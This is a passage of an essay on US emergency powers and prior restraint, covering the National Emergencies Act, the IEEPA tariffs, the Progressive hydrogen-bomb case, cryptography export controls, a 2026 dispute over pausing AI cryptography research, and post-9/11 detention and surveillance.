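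The act contained three safeguards. An emergency would expire after a year unless the president renewed it, Congress would consider every six months whether to end it, and the two houses could end it at any time by majority vote without the president's signature. Congress ignored the six-month reviews for more than forty years, and the president can renew an emergency just by issuing a notice.

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court removed the remaining safeguard, Congress's power to end an emergency without the president's signature. The government had agreed to let Jagdish Chadha, a former student whose visa had expired, stay in the country, and the House of Representatives had voted to overrule that decision under a law that let it do so. The Court held that when Congress changes someone's legal rights, the Constitution requires both houses to pass the measure and the president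 to have a chance to veto it. Votes to end an emergency without the president's signature did not meet this requirement, so in 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

As a result, 34 senators can keep an emergency in force if the president wants it, because Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. The new procedure works when the president agrees, as in April 2023, when Joe Biden signed the resolution that ended the COVID-19 emergency.

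The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, current to June 24, 2026, lists at least 45 emergencies in force, compared with the four that had alarmed the Senate. Jimmy Carter declared the oldest in November 1979 during the Iranian hostage crisis, and Donald Trump renewed it in November 2025. Another Iranian emergency technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because of a mistimed renewal, and the president then renewed it as usual.

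Nearly all of the 45 declarations are the legal basis for sanctions against particular governments, companies or people, and most Americans never notice them, so the count doesn't mean that the country is in 45 crises. It does show that few emergencies have ended because of the yearly expiry. The Sedition Act of 1798 lapsed because the House had to vote to renew it and refused. Under the yearly expiry, the president decides whether to renew his own powers, and he has much less reason to refuse than the House did.

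### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

Most of these sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which replaced most peacetime use of the Trading with the Enemy Act, a law from the First World War. According to figures Healy cites, IEEPA was the basis for 69 of the 78 emergency declarations between 1977 and 2023.

To use it, a president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The president may then investigate, regulate, block or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. In practice the Treasury freezes bank accounts and forbids Americans to trade with the people or countries it has named, and willful violations are crimes.

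Goitein points out that the act lets the government freeze property, but lets it take ownership only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack, and only from a foreign enemy. Presidents also may not use the act to stop personal communications or trade in informational materials such as books and films. But Healy notes that it does not protect Americans from being targeted, as the Minneapolis businessman Garad Jama was after September 11.

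The requirement of a threat has done little to limit presidents. In 2015 Barack Obama declared an emergency over Venezuela to impose sanctions, and his officials then assured the public that Venezuela posed no danger to the country, according to an article from the Brennan Center. Congress mostly accepted such declarations because it was content to leave sanctions to presidents. Courts have also been reluctant to question them. Healy cites a 1986 case in which a federal court in Massachusetts would not second-guess "the wisdom of the President's judgment" about the extent of a threat.

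### The border wall declaration of 2019

Until 2019, presidents rarely declared national emergencies except to impose sanctions, and the few others followed events such as the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina. On February 15, 2019, Trump declared one at the Mexican border after Congress had repeatedly refused the money he wanted for a wall. The declaration let him use a statute on emergency military construction that presidents had used only before the Gulf War and after September 11. He began moving billions of dollars to the wall from military projects, including fire and aircraft rescue stations.

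There was little evidence of a sudden crisis. Illegal crossings were near their lowest level in about forty years. Trump said that he could build the wall over a longer period and "didn't need to do this", but wanted to do it faster.

Truman's lawyers did not rely on any statute to justify seizing the mills, so he would have lost nothing by admitting that Congress had refused him that power. Trump was in a better position because he could cite a statute. Congress had refused to pay for a wall, which under Jackson's scheme put the president's power at its weakest, but decades earlier it had passed the construction statute, which let him claim that his power was at its strongest. Any standby statute with loose conditions lets a president use an old Congress's general permission against the current Congress's specific refusal.

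Both houses voted to end the emergency, with 12 Republican senators in favor, and Trump vetoed the resolution. They passed another resolution later that year, which he also vetoed. Congress failed to override either veto. In October 2020 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the wall was not military construction covered by the statute. The ruling rested on the statute's wording, and the Supreme Court never decided the question. Biden ended the emergency on his first day in office in 2021, and Trump reinstated it on the day he returned in 2025.

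Biden also tried to use emergency powers for a policy that Congress had not enacted. In 2022 he cited the COVID-19 emergency in a plan to cancel up to $20,000 of student debt per borrower. The plan relied on a law passed after September 11 that lets the education secretary "waive or modify" loan rules in an emergency. The Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that the law did not authorize the plan, which would have canceled about $430 billion of debt.

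### The tariffs of 2025

Trump declared nine national emergencies in the first eight months of his second term. Presidents from 1981 to the start of that term averaged about seven every four years, according to a New York Times analysis carried by The Spokesman-Review. He used five of the nine to impose tariffs under IEEPA, which no president had used for tariffs before.

Three of them, one each for Canada, Mexico and China, concerned illegal drugs and led to tariffs of 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10 percent on most Chinese goods. Another, declared on April 2, 2025, concerned the trade deficit and led to a tariff of at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner. Trump then changed the rates repeatedly. Within about a week the trade-deficit tariff on China went from 34 to 84 to 125 percent, which made the total on most Chinese goods 145 percent. The fifth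 emergency, declared in July, concerned Brazil, which was prosecuting its former president Jair Bolsonaro, and led to a tariff on Brazilian goods.

The small businesses and 12 states that sued over the tariffs mainly argued that IEEPA does not allow tariffs at all, even in a genuine emergency. The drug trade kills many Americans, and trade deficits may well have weakened American manufacturing, but the deficits are harder to describe as an "unusual" threat because Trump's own order called them "large and persistent".

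The Supreme Court agreed with them by 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts started from the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to tax. A tariff is a tax on imports, and the government conceded that a president has no inherent power to impose one in peacetime. It relied entirely on IEEPA, which lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Roberts replied that many statutes let officials regulate something, but the government could not name one in which the power to regulate included the power to tax. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so reading "regulate" to include taxing would have made part of the act unconstitutional.

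Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued in dissent that if a president may prohibit imports altogether, he may take the milder step of taxing them. He also had a precedent in a 1975 appeals court ruling, which upheld Nixon's temporary 1971 tariff of up to 10 percent under wording in the Trading with the Enemy Act. Congress reused that wording in IEEPA two years later. Roberts answered that tariffs are different in kind because they raise revenue, and that one ruling from a specialized court had not settled what the words meant. The ruling on Nixon's tariff is the dissent's best evidence, although that tariff lasted less than five months and had a fixed ceiling.

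The Court did not decide whether drugs or trade deficits were an emergency. Roberts discussed the risk of emergency powers in a part of his opinion that only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined. He noted that, in the government's view, courts could not review the declaration, so a president could tax any import at any rate by declaring an emergency, and only a veto-proof majority in Congress could stop him. Roberts rejected the government's request to read emergency statutes generously. He quoted Jackson's warning that emergency powers tend to kindle emergencies, and wrote that a president needs clear permission from Congress for so large a power, even in an emergency. Elena Kagan and two other liberal justices reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way.

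In a separate opinion, Gorsuch pointed out that the liberal justices had read emergency and health statutes much more broadly when Biden's administration used them for student debt and vaccine rules. He also noted that the three dissenters had joined earlier rulings that required clear permission from Congress. Both criticisms have some merit. Justices who say an emergency does not change how they read a statute can still disagree about which presidents' emergencies justify a generous reading.

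Trump ordered an end to the IEEPA tariffs on the day of the ruling, more than a year after he first ordered them. He kept the trade-deficit emergency in place and renewed it on March 24, 2026. The Court held that the power to "regulate" imports does not include tariffs, but it declined to define the power's other limits, and the act still includes the power to "prohibit" imports. A president may therefore still be able to ban imports under the act even though he cannot use it to tax them.

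### Proposals to make declarations lapse

Since 2019, members of both parties have introduced bills to restore Congress's control over emergency declarations. Under most of them, a declaration would expire after 30 days unless both houses approved it. Any member could force a vote, and senators could not filibuster it. An approved emergency could last up to a year, and each renewal would need another vote. Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, first proposed this approach, and House Democrats included it in a bill that passed the House in December 2021 but never became law.

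The bills would reverse the effect of *Chadha*, which left Congress needing two-thirds of each house to stop an emergency. The president would instead need a majority of each house to continue one. The border wall declaration would have ended after a month, since both houses opposed it. The bills would also satisfy Jackson's rule, because someone other than the president would control how long the powers lasted.

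One argument against the bills is that a divided Congress might let a real emergency lapse. Lincoln argued similarly in 1861 that a rebellion could prevent Congress from meeting at all. The thirty-day period answers much of this objection, since Congress can usually assemble in that time, but members could still meet and deadlock. Another objection is that if a bill covered sanctions, Congress would have to vote on some forty emergencies every year, and members might approve them all without much thought. But a bill that left sanctions out would miss most of the problem, as Healy argues. He would also limit IEEPA directly, for example by forbidding its use against Americans or at least guaranteeing them better due process.

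Some progressives objected for a more specific reason: they wanted Biden to declare a climate emergency, which Congress would probably not have approved. The Brennan Center article replies that climate change is extremely serious but is not a sudden problem that temporary powers could solve, and that Congress had considered it for years. It adds that most federal powers for pandemics come from other laws, so the reform would hardly affect them. The reply is persuasive about climate change, but it assumes that Congress's failure to act is itself a decision, which people who think a slow disaster is becoming urgent will not always accept.

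Diamond notes that Trump would almost certainly veto any such bill, and looks to the courts instead. He accepts that judges often treat an emergency declaration as a political question that is not theirs to decide. But they can review what agencies do under it, and he wants them to hold hearings and demand evidence when an emergency looks like a pretext. His main example is the energy emergency Trump declared in January 2025, citing insufficient supply, while the administration was blocking wind power projects. A court could compare those two facts without secret intelligence, so this is an easier case than most wartime claims.

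## Attempts to censor dangerous technical knowledge: the hydrogen bomb article and cryptography

Officials who want to suppress dangerous knowledge cannot prove the danger in open court without spreading the knowledge, a problem Lincoln and DeWitt did not have. The two best-documented American attempts to suppress technical knowledge concern nuclear weapons and cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. In both fields, people outside the government had independently worked out what officials wanted to hide.

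### The rule against prior restraint

The Federalists who defended the Sedition Act of 1798 agreed with its critics that the government may not stop words before publication. The Supreme Court first enforced that principle against a state in 1931. A Minnesota law let judges shut down any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and a county attorney used it against Jay Near's *Saturday Press*. The paper had published antisemitic articles accusing the Minneapolis police chief of taking graft and protecting gangsters. A judge permanently banned the paper.

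In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to strike down a Minnesota law under which a publisher had to convince a judge that his accusations were true and his motives good, or stop printing. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes called this "the essence of censorship". Officials wronged by a newspaper could sue for libel after publication.

Hughes added that the rule had exceptions. He wrote that nobody would question a wartime government's power to prevent publication of "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops". He did not need the remark to decide the case, but later judges have treated it as the source of a national security exception. His example is narrow because the secret is specific, the harm could follow within days, and the need for secrecy ends when the ship arrives.

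The Court tested the exception in 1971, when *The New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg had copied. The Nixon administration obtained court orders that stopped the *Times* from publishing the papers for 15 days, and then stopped *The Washington Post* too. The Court ruled 6 to 3 that the government had not justified the restraint. All nine justices wrote separately. Lawyers most often quote Potter Stewart, who wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Thurgood Marshall cited the steel seizure case and pointed out that Congress had refused to give presidents this kind of power over the press. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication.

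### The article and the "born secret" doctrine

Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, spent months in 1978 using public documents, interviews and tours of weapons plants to work out how a hydrogen bomb functions. *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to publish his article to show that official secrecy protected nobody and stifled debate about nuclear weapons. On February 27, 1979, its managing editor sent the manuscript to the Department of Energy and asked officials to check its accuracy.

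The officials replied that much of it was secret and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on March 9 and an injunction on March 26.

The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which defines "Restricted Data" to include "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless officials have declassified it. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine because weapons data is restricted from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, while ordinary classification begins when an official marks a government document. Read literally, the act forbids a physicist who works out a bomb design on her own from telling anyone if she has reason to believe the disclosure will harm the United States or help a foreign nation.

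The government's lawyers also argued that even public facts could become secret once someone collected and combined them in a dangerous form.

### Was the information already public?

The magazine's lawyers said that any diligent reader could find the information and that other countries already had it or could get it. Hans Bethe, the government's best witness, swore that the public literature did not contain the article's design ideas. He had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the Second World War. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the judge agreed that some key concepts were not public. He observed that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test.

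Morland's own success was the obvious objection, since he had never seen a classified document. Warren answered that it takes skill to recognize which public facts matter. His example was the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. The example also supports the other side, because if one able person can infer a secret from public material, so can a foreign weapons laboratory, whose staff would know far more physics than Morland did.

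### Warren's argument from irreversible harm

Warren conceded that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many scientists. But he found that it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and "move faster."

He then compared the two mistakes he could make. If he wrongly silenced the magazine, he would seriously damage press freedom, but people can repeal bad laws and correct judges' errors. If he wrongly let it publish, he could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which nobody could undo. He called this the "disparity of risk" and ruled for the government.

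The asymmetry is a good reason for a short delay while a judge finds out the facts. It is a weaker reason for a lasting ban, because Warren compared the worst outcomes and hardly considered how likely each was. For the article to cause a nuclear war, a country would have to want the bomb, have the industry to build it, succeed because of Morland's account and then use it. Learned Hand's formula in the Communist cases at least discounted the harm by its improbability, whereas Warren's reasoning would justify almost any restriction if the feared disaster were big enough.

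Warren also had to fit the article into the wartime exception. He reasoned that nuclear war can now start without warning, so publishing bomb designs resembles publishing troop movements. But the speed at which a war can start does not affect how long a country needs to build a bomb, and Stewart's test required the harm to follow directly and immediately from the publication. Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers case partly because Congress had passed a statute on nuclear secrets. That was his best legal point, but he weakened it by concluding that he could have issued the injunction without any statute.

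Warren was uneasy about the injunction and wrote that he knew of no earlier American one of this kind. He offered the two sides a panel of weapons scientists and journalists to mediate, but the attempt failed. He had declined to appoint independent experts because he thought they would only add more conflicting opinions.

### Why the case collapsed

In May 1979 a researcher working for the ACLU found a detailed report on hydrogen weapons on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government said it had declassified the report by mistake and withdrew it, and Warren kept the injunction in place.

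Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who collected documents about nuclear weapons, then described much of the same design in a long letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The government got a court order against a student paper in Berkeley, but on September 16 a small Wisconsin daily, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed the letter. The Justice Department dropped the case the next day because there was no longer a secret to protect.

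The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records only that the appeal was dismissed on October 1. The magazine published the article in November. No higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning, but Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, says it still provides precedent for disputes over classification. The definition of Restricted Data remains law, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the government may apply it to a private citizen's own work.

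The injunction delayed the article by about half a year. Meanwhile, the lawsuit made Morland's work famous and drew other amateurs to the subject. The government's sworn statements also confirmed his main ideas to foreign governments. Without the suit, their weapons laboratories would have had to guess whether a freelance writer's theory was correct.

### Warnings and secrecy orders for cryptographers, 1977–1981

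Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had little competition from American universities. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a method that lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over an open line. The next year three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) invented RSA, a cipher that still protects much of the internet. They offered a copy of their paper to anyone who mailed them a stamped envelope.

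In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society that published cryptography papers and held conferences. He warned that publishing or presenting such work might break the arms export laws, because foreigners would read it. He wrote as a private member, and the agency said he had acted on his own. MIT stopped mailing the RSA paper for several months. Stanford's lawyers told Hellman they could defend him but perhaps not his students, so at a conference that October he presented his students' results himself.

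The government also issued formal secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets it forbid patent applicants to disclose their inventions, with a penalty of up to two years in prison. In April 1978 it imposed such orders on George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who had designed a cipher device, and on a Seattle group that had built a cheap voice scrambler. Both went to the press, and the government withdrew the orders within months.

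That May, Justice Department lawyers concluded in a confidential memo that requiring a license to publish cryptographic research would be an unconstitutional prior restraint. The State Department left the rules unchanged, and researchers did not learn of the advice until years later.

Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then tried persuasion. In 1981, a committee of academics and officials proposed that researchers send their papers to the agency before publication. Both submitting papers and making any requested changes were voluntary. One member, Davida, dissented because he thought the scheme would chill research. In practice, the agency asked for few changes, and American cryptography flourished in the 1980s.

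The arrangement worked partly because authors could say no, and companies were more cautious than professors. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's, and Xerox agreed. Somebody passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy activist, who posted it online.

### Export controls and whether code is speech

The government controlled encryption software as a munition, so anyone exporting a strong program needed a license from the State Department. Posting a program on the internet counted as export. Philip Zimmermann was under criminal investigation for about three years after PGP, an encryption program he had written, spread abroad. Prosecutors dropped the matter in 1996. Officials told the engineer Phil Karn that he could freely export a textbook containing encryption programs but not a floppy disk with the same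 programs.

President Bill Clinton moved most encryption software to the Commerce Department's list at the end of 1996. Congress had let the main export statute lapse in 1994, and Clinton had kept the department's export controls in force by declaring a national emergency under IEEPA, the statute later used to impose the 2025 tariffs.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a cipher he had written and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a license, and he sued in 1995. The trial judge was Marilyn Patel, who had vacated Fred Korematsu's conviction eleven years earlier. She ruled that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech, and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint.

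A Ninth Circuit panel agreed, 2 to 1, in May 1999. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The rules let officials refuse a license for almost any reason, set no firm deadline for a decision, and barred applicants from going to court. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for making a computer encrypt data. The full court then decided to rehear the case, which canceled the panel's opinion. In January 2000 the government relaxed the rules to let people post most public encryption code after notifying officials, and the rehearing never took place.

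Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for his course. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is a means of exchanging ideas about programming. But the court said that judges should apply a milder test than strict scrutiny to rules aimed at what the code does. It sent the case back to the lower court because the rules had changed.

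Lawyers often summarize *Bernstein* and *Junger* as holding that code is speech. Only *Junger* remains a binding appellate ruling, and it did not hold that the export controls were unconstitutional. It is an open question how far *Junger*'s reasoning extends to AI models, since nobody reads their numerical weights to learn an idea.

### The request to pause cryptography research in 2026

On December 2, 2026, the NSA urged the organizations that run the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer ciphers meant to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, do not affect the new US standards and are not an immediate threat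 to the public. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. Both companies plan to finish moving their systems to the new ciphers in the first half of 2027.

According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), *The New York Times* had reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked the two companies to pause this research and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. A Reuters article, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), also named Google. Its two unnamed sources said Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one said Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

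The same sources said the agency was considering lasting rules under which people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would see significant code-breaking findings first, and companies would limit customers' ability to find weaknesses in ciphers. Academics could lose access to AI tools for encryption research, according to Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026).

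The agency disputes at least part of this, and on December 8 it pushed back on the reports of a requested pause, as the Scripps journalist Maura Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. The companies' statement does not mention a pause either. In it, the companies defend testing models for code-breaking ability, arguing that early discovery gives defenders time. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, which would be odd to include if nobody had asked them to slow down.

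#### The arguments for and against a pause

The case for a pause rests mainly on the risk of theft. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Axios reported that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. Timing is also a good argument for a pause, because new ciphers that fix the weaknesses in the old ones are already known, and organizations must switch to them whatever else researchers find. Finding more attacks on the old ciphers would therefore help defenders only a little, while a thief could use the attacks at once. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that such decisions were up to the government.

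Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should be careful about what they disclose and when, but objects to slowing discovery itself. She argues that people trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her company sells encryption products, but the argument is standard among cryptographers. It is strongest for the new ciphers, because much of the world's data will soon depend on them and a flaw found after the switch to them would be far more expensive. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, similarly argues that limits on finding weaknesses would leave both the public and the government more exposed.

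Goldwasser's distinction also matters legally. A secret attack on a cipher in daily use resembles the troopship example in *Near* much more than Morland's article did. The secret is specific, criminals could use it soon after publication, and the danger shrinks as organizations replace the cipher. A court might well uphold a short order against publishing such a method. A halt to research is much broader. It applies before anyone knows what the research will find, so a judge has no text to examine, whereas Warren had Morland's article.

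#### Authority and review

None of the laws from the earlier disputes clearly authorizes a general halt. The Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear data, the Invention Secrecy Act covers patent applications, and the president's classification system covers information the government owns, produces or controls. Export rules may come closest, since they can restrict sharing unpublished technology with foreign employees. Reuters could not determine whether the NSA's proposals would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

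If the companies agreed to a request, a court has no order to review. Whether such a request amounts to coercion is a separate legal question. Academics who lose access to a model would find it hard to sue, because a private company would have refused them. VandeHei reports that the NSA also scrutinizes and sometimes slows unreleased models, "like a secret regulatory regime", though he thinks the cooperation on encryption is sensible.

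### What secrecy achieved and what it cost

Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity researcher, told Reuters that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". He has mostly been right, but the time that discoveries have stayed secret has varied widely. British government mathematicians worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography in secret in the early 1970s, and academics found them independently within a few years. IBM's engineers discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers in 1974 and kept it quiet at the NSA's request while they designed a government standard to resist it. Academics did not publish the technique until about 1990.

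IBM's secret lasted because few people were looking for it and the company had already fixed its own cipher. Neither condition holds in 2026. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, and one of Reuters's sources cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. By that estimate, Anthropic's pause of nearly two months has used up much of the lead. A rival would still need a comparable model and a lot of computing power, so the secret may last longer than 90 days, but probably not for years.

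Export controls lasted longest and had the largest effects, good and bad. They kept strong encryption out of many exported products for much of the 1990s, which presumably helped the NSA read foreign messages, though the agency has never published evidence of how much. Companies sold weakened versions abroad, and in 1995 a French student broke a message protected by one of them in eight days. Many websites still supported the weak ciphers after the rules changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers, including those used by Americans, into using them.

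The harm from the 2026 pause is harder to see, because the work it affects is secret. One of Reuters's sources said that leading American companies were at a virtual standstill just when people most needed to know which ciphers were safe. The other said that some foreign cryptographers might be forbidden to see their own results. Once organizations have replaced the old ciphers, there should be much less reason to hide attacks on them. But anyone who has stored old encrypted messages could still read them with a working attack, so officials will be able to argue for secrecy long after 2027.

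## Detention and surveillance after September 11, and COVID-19 restrictions

The Supreme Court decided *Milligan* after the Civil War ended, and in *Korematsu* it deferred to the army during World War II. After September 11, 2001, and again during the COVID-19 pandemic, it ruled against the government while the danger was still present. Churches in New York won about eight months after the first lockdowns, but some prisoners at Guantánamo waited more than six years.

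### Detention without charge

Al-Qaeda killed about 3,000 people on September 11. Within days Congress passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force, which let the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those he determined had carried out or aided the attacks. The authorization does not mention detention and has no expiry date. George W. Bush's administration relied on it to hold people it called enemy combatants without charge until the end of hostilities. Armies have long held captured soldiers to keep them from fighting again. But these captives mostly wore no uniform, so it was often unclear who was a fighter, and nobody could say when a war against terrorism would end.

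Yaser Hamdi was an American citizen born in Louisiana and raised in Saudi Arabia. An Afghan militia seized him in 2001 and handed him to the US military, which sent him to the naval base at Guantánamo Bay, Cuba, in January 2002. The military moved him to a navy jail in Virginia after learning he was a citizen. His father petitioned for habeas corpus that June, and later said his son had gone to Afghanistan to do relief work. The government's only evidence in court was a statement by a Pentagon adviser who had read reports of the capture. The adviser wrote that Hamdi had joined a Taliban unit and surrendered a rifle. The trial judge called this "little more than the government's 'say-so'", but an appeals court ruled that Hamdi had no right to a hearing on the facts.

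On June 28, 2004, eight of the nine Supreme Court justices, all but Clarence Thomas, rejected the government's position in *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld*. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for four of them, accepted that Congress had implicitly authorized the detention of combatants, which satisfied the 1971 law against detaining citizens without an act of Congress. Applying the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, she concluded that a citizen must receive notice of the factual basis for his detention and a fair chance to rebut it before a neutral decision-maker. A state of war, she wrote, "is not a blank check for the President". The hearing could still favor the government, since officials could use hearsay and the detainee might have to disprove their account. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by John Paul Stevens, would have gone further and required the government to charge a citizen with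 a crime unless Congress suspended habeas corpus.

The government never gave Hamdi the hearing. In October 2004 it flew him to Saudi Arabia after he agreed to give up his citizenship, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that it had to hold him to keep him off the battlefield. The Supreme Court never ruled on the detention of José Padilla, a citizen whom federal agents arrested at a Chicago airport in 2002. It dismissed his first case because his lawyer had filed in the wrong district. In late 2005, days before its brief was due in his second case, the government charged him in an ordinary criminal court, and the justices declined to hear the second case. The Alien Enemies Act case in Texas ended similarly in 2026.

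### Guantánamo, from *Rasul* to *Boumediene*

On the day of the *Hamdi* ruling, the Court held in *Rasul v. Bush* that the federal habeas statute covered foreigners held at Guantánamo. Congress amended the statute in December 2005 to bar habeas petitions from the base, leaving detainees a limited appeal to one court.

Salim Hamdan, a Yemeni who had been Osama bin Laden's driver, already had a case pending when Congress passed the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005. Bush had chosen him for trial by a military commission whose rules let officials exclude him from parts of his trial and never tell him what evidence they presented there. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 3 on June 29, 2006, that the new law did not cover pending cases and that the commission was illegal. Congress had not specifically authorized it, and its procedures violated both American military law and the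 Geneva Conventions. Although the majority was willing to assume that Hamdan was dangerous, it held that the government could depart from the rules for courts-martial only as far as the emergency required, and that it had not shown why terrorism required excluding a defendant from his trial.

Because *Hamdan* rested on statutes and treaties, Congress could supply the missing authority, and it did so that October. It also extended the ban on habeas petitions to every pending Guantánamo case, so the detainees could now rely only on the Constitution.

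Bosnian police arrested Lakhdar Boumediene, an Algerian-born citizen of Bosnia, and five other men in 2001. *Boumediene v. Bush*, a summary for law students by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, reports that Bosnia's highest court ordered the men's release in January 2002 because no evidence supported the accusation. Bosnian police handed them to the United States that night. At Guantánamo, a panel of military officers classified each of them as an enemy combatant. Detainees had no lawyer before these panels and might not learn the most important allegations against them. One of the six, Mohamed Nechla, asked his panel to contact his employer. The panel agreed that the testimony was relevant but decided the employer was not reasonably available.

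On June 12, 2008, the Supreme Court held 5 to 4 in *Boumediene v. Bush* that the Suspension Clause applies at Guantánamo and that Congress had unconstitutionally suspended habeas corpus there. The government had argued that the base belongs to Cuba, although the United States had controlled it completely for more than a century. Justice Anthony Kennedy replied that the elected branches cannot "switch the Constitution on or off at will", and wrote that the laws and the Constitution are "designed to survive, and remain in force, in extraordinary times". He allowed the military a reasonable period to screen prisoners before judicial review and allowed judges to delay hearings in a real emergency, but he concluded that six years was too long.

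In dissent, Chief Justice John Roberts complained that the Court had struck down "the most generous set of procedural protections ever afforded aliens" held as enemy combatants, before any detainee had used them fully. Scalia predicted that the decision would "almost certainly cause more Americans to be killed." Justice David Souter replied that talk of haste had a "hollow ring" when some prisoners had been locked up for six years. Roberts had a fair point that Congress had designed a system, but it was slow. More than two years after detainees filed the first appeals under it, no court had decided one on the merits.

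In November 2008 a federal judge found that the case against Boumediene rested on a single unnamed source, and ordered him, Nechla and three others released. Boumediene reached France in May 2009. Detainees won most of the early hearings, but from 2010 appeals judges told trial courts to read the government's evidence more generously, after which detainees won very few. Most of the roughly 780 men once held at Guantánamo left because the executive branch decided to transfer them. Crawford (2026) reported in *Guantánamo’s “legal black hole” remains US headache* that 15 were still there in July 2026. In *Guantanamo Bay now a 'geriatric prison' after nearly 25 years*, Brest (2026) saw no end in sight unless the government acts.

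### Warrantless surveillance and its secret legal basis

The detentions at Guantánamo were public knowledge, but the NSA's surveillance program stayed secret for four years. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 generally required the government to get an order from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for intelligence. In October 2001 Bush authorized the NSA to bypass that court. The agency intercepted calls and emails between the United States and other countries when it suspected a link to terrorism. It also collected records of Americans' calls and emails in bulk, including phone numbers, times and durations.

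John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer, wrote the main legal defense of the surveillance program in November 2001, after it had begun and without his supervisor's knowledge. He argued that FISA could not restrict the president's wartime surveillance. He did not discuss *Youngstown*, the obvious precedent, which held that a president's power is weakest when he defies a statute. In March 2004, Yoo's successors refused to approve the program. Bush renewed it without their approval and changed it only after senior officials threatened to resign. In 2009, the inspectors general of five agencies called it "extraordinary and inappropriate" to have relied on Yoo alone.

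*The New York Times* revealed the wiretapping in December 2005, having held the story for about a year after officials asked it not to publish. The administration then argued that Congress had implicitly approved the program in 2001, just as the Supreme Court had found in *Hamdi* that it approved detention. But FISA already had a wartime exception, which allowed 15 days of warrantless surveillance after a declaration of war, so it is hard to believe that Congress had silently allowed four years of it. A judge in Detroit ruled the wiretapping illegal in 2006. An appeals court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had listened to them, and the government would not reveal whom it had listened to.

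Congress approved a version of the program with a temporary law in 2007 and a longer-lasting one in July 2008. Section 702 of FISA, part of the 2008 law, lets the government collect foreigners' communications without an individual order for each target. A court reviews the general procedures every year. Congress also protected the phone companies from lawsuits over their earlier help, much as the Habeas Corpus Act of 1863 had protected Lincoln's officers.

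### What reviews found about bulk phone records

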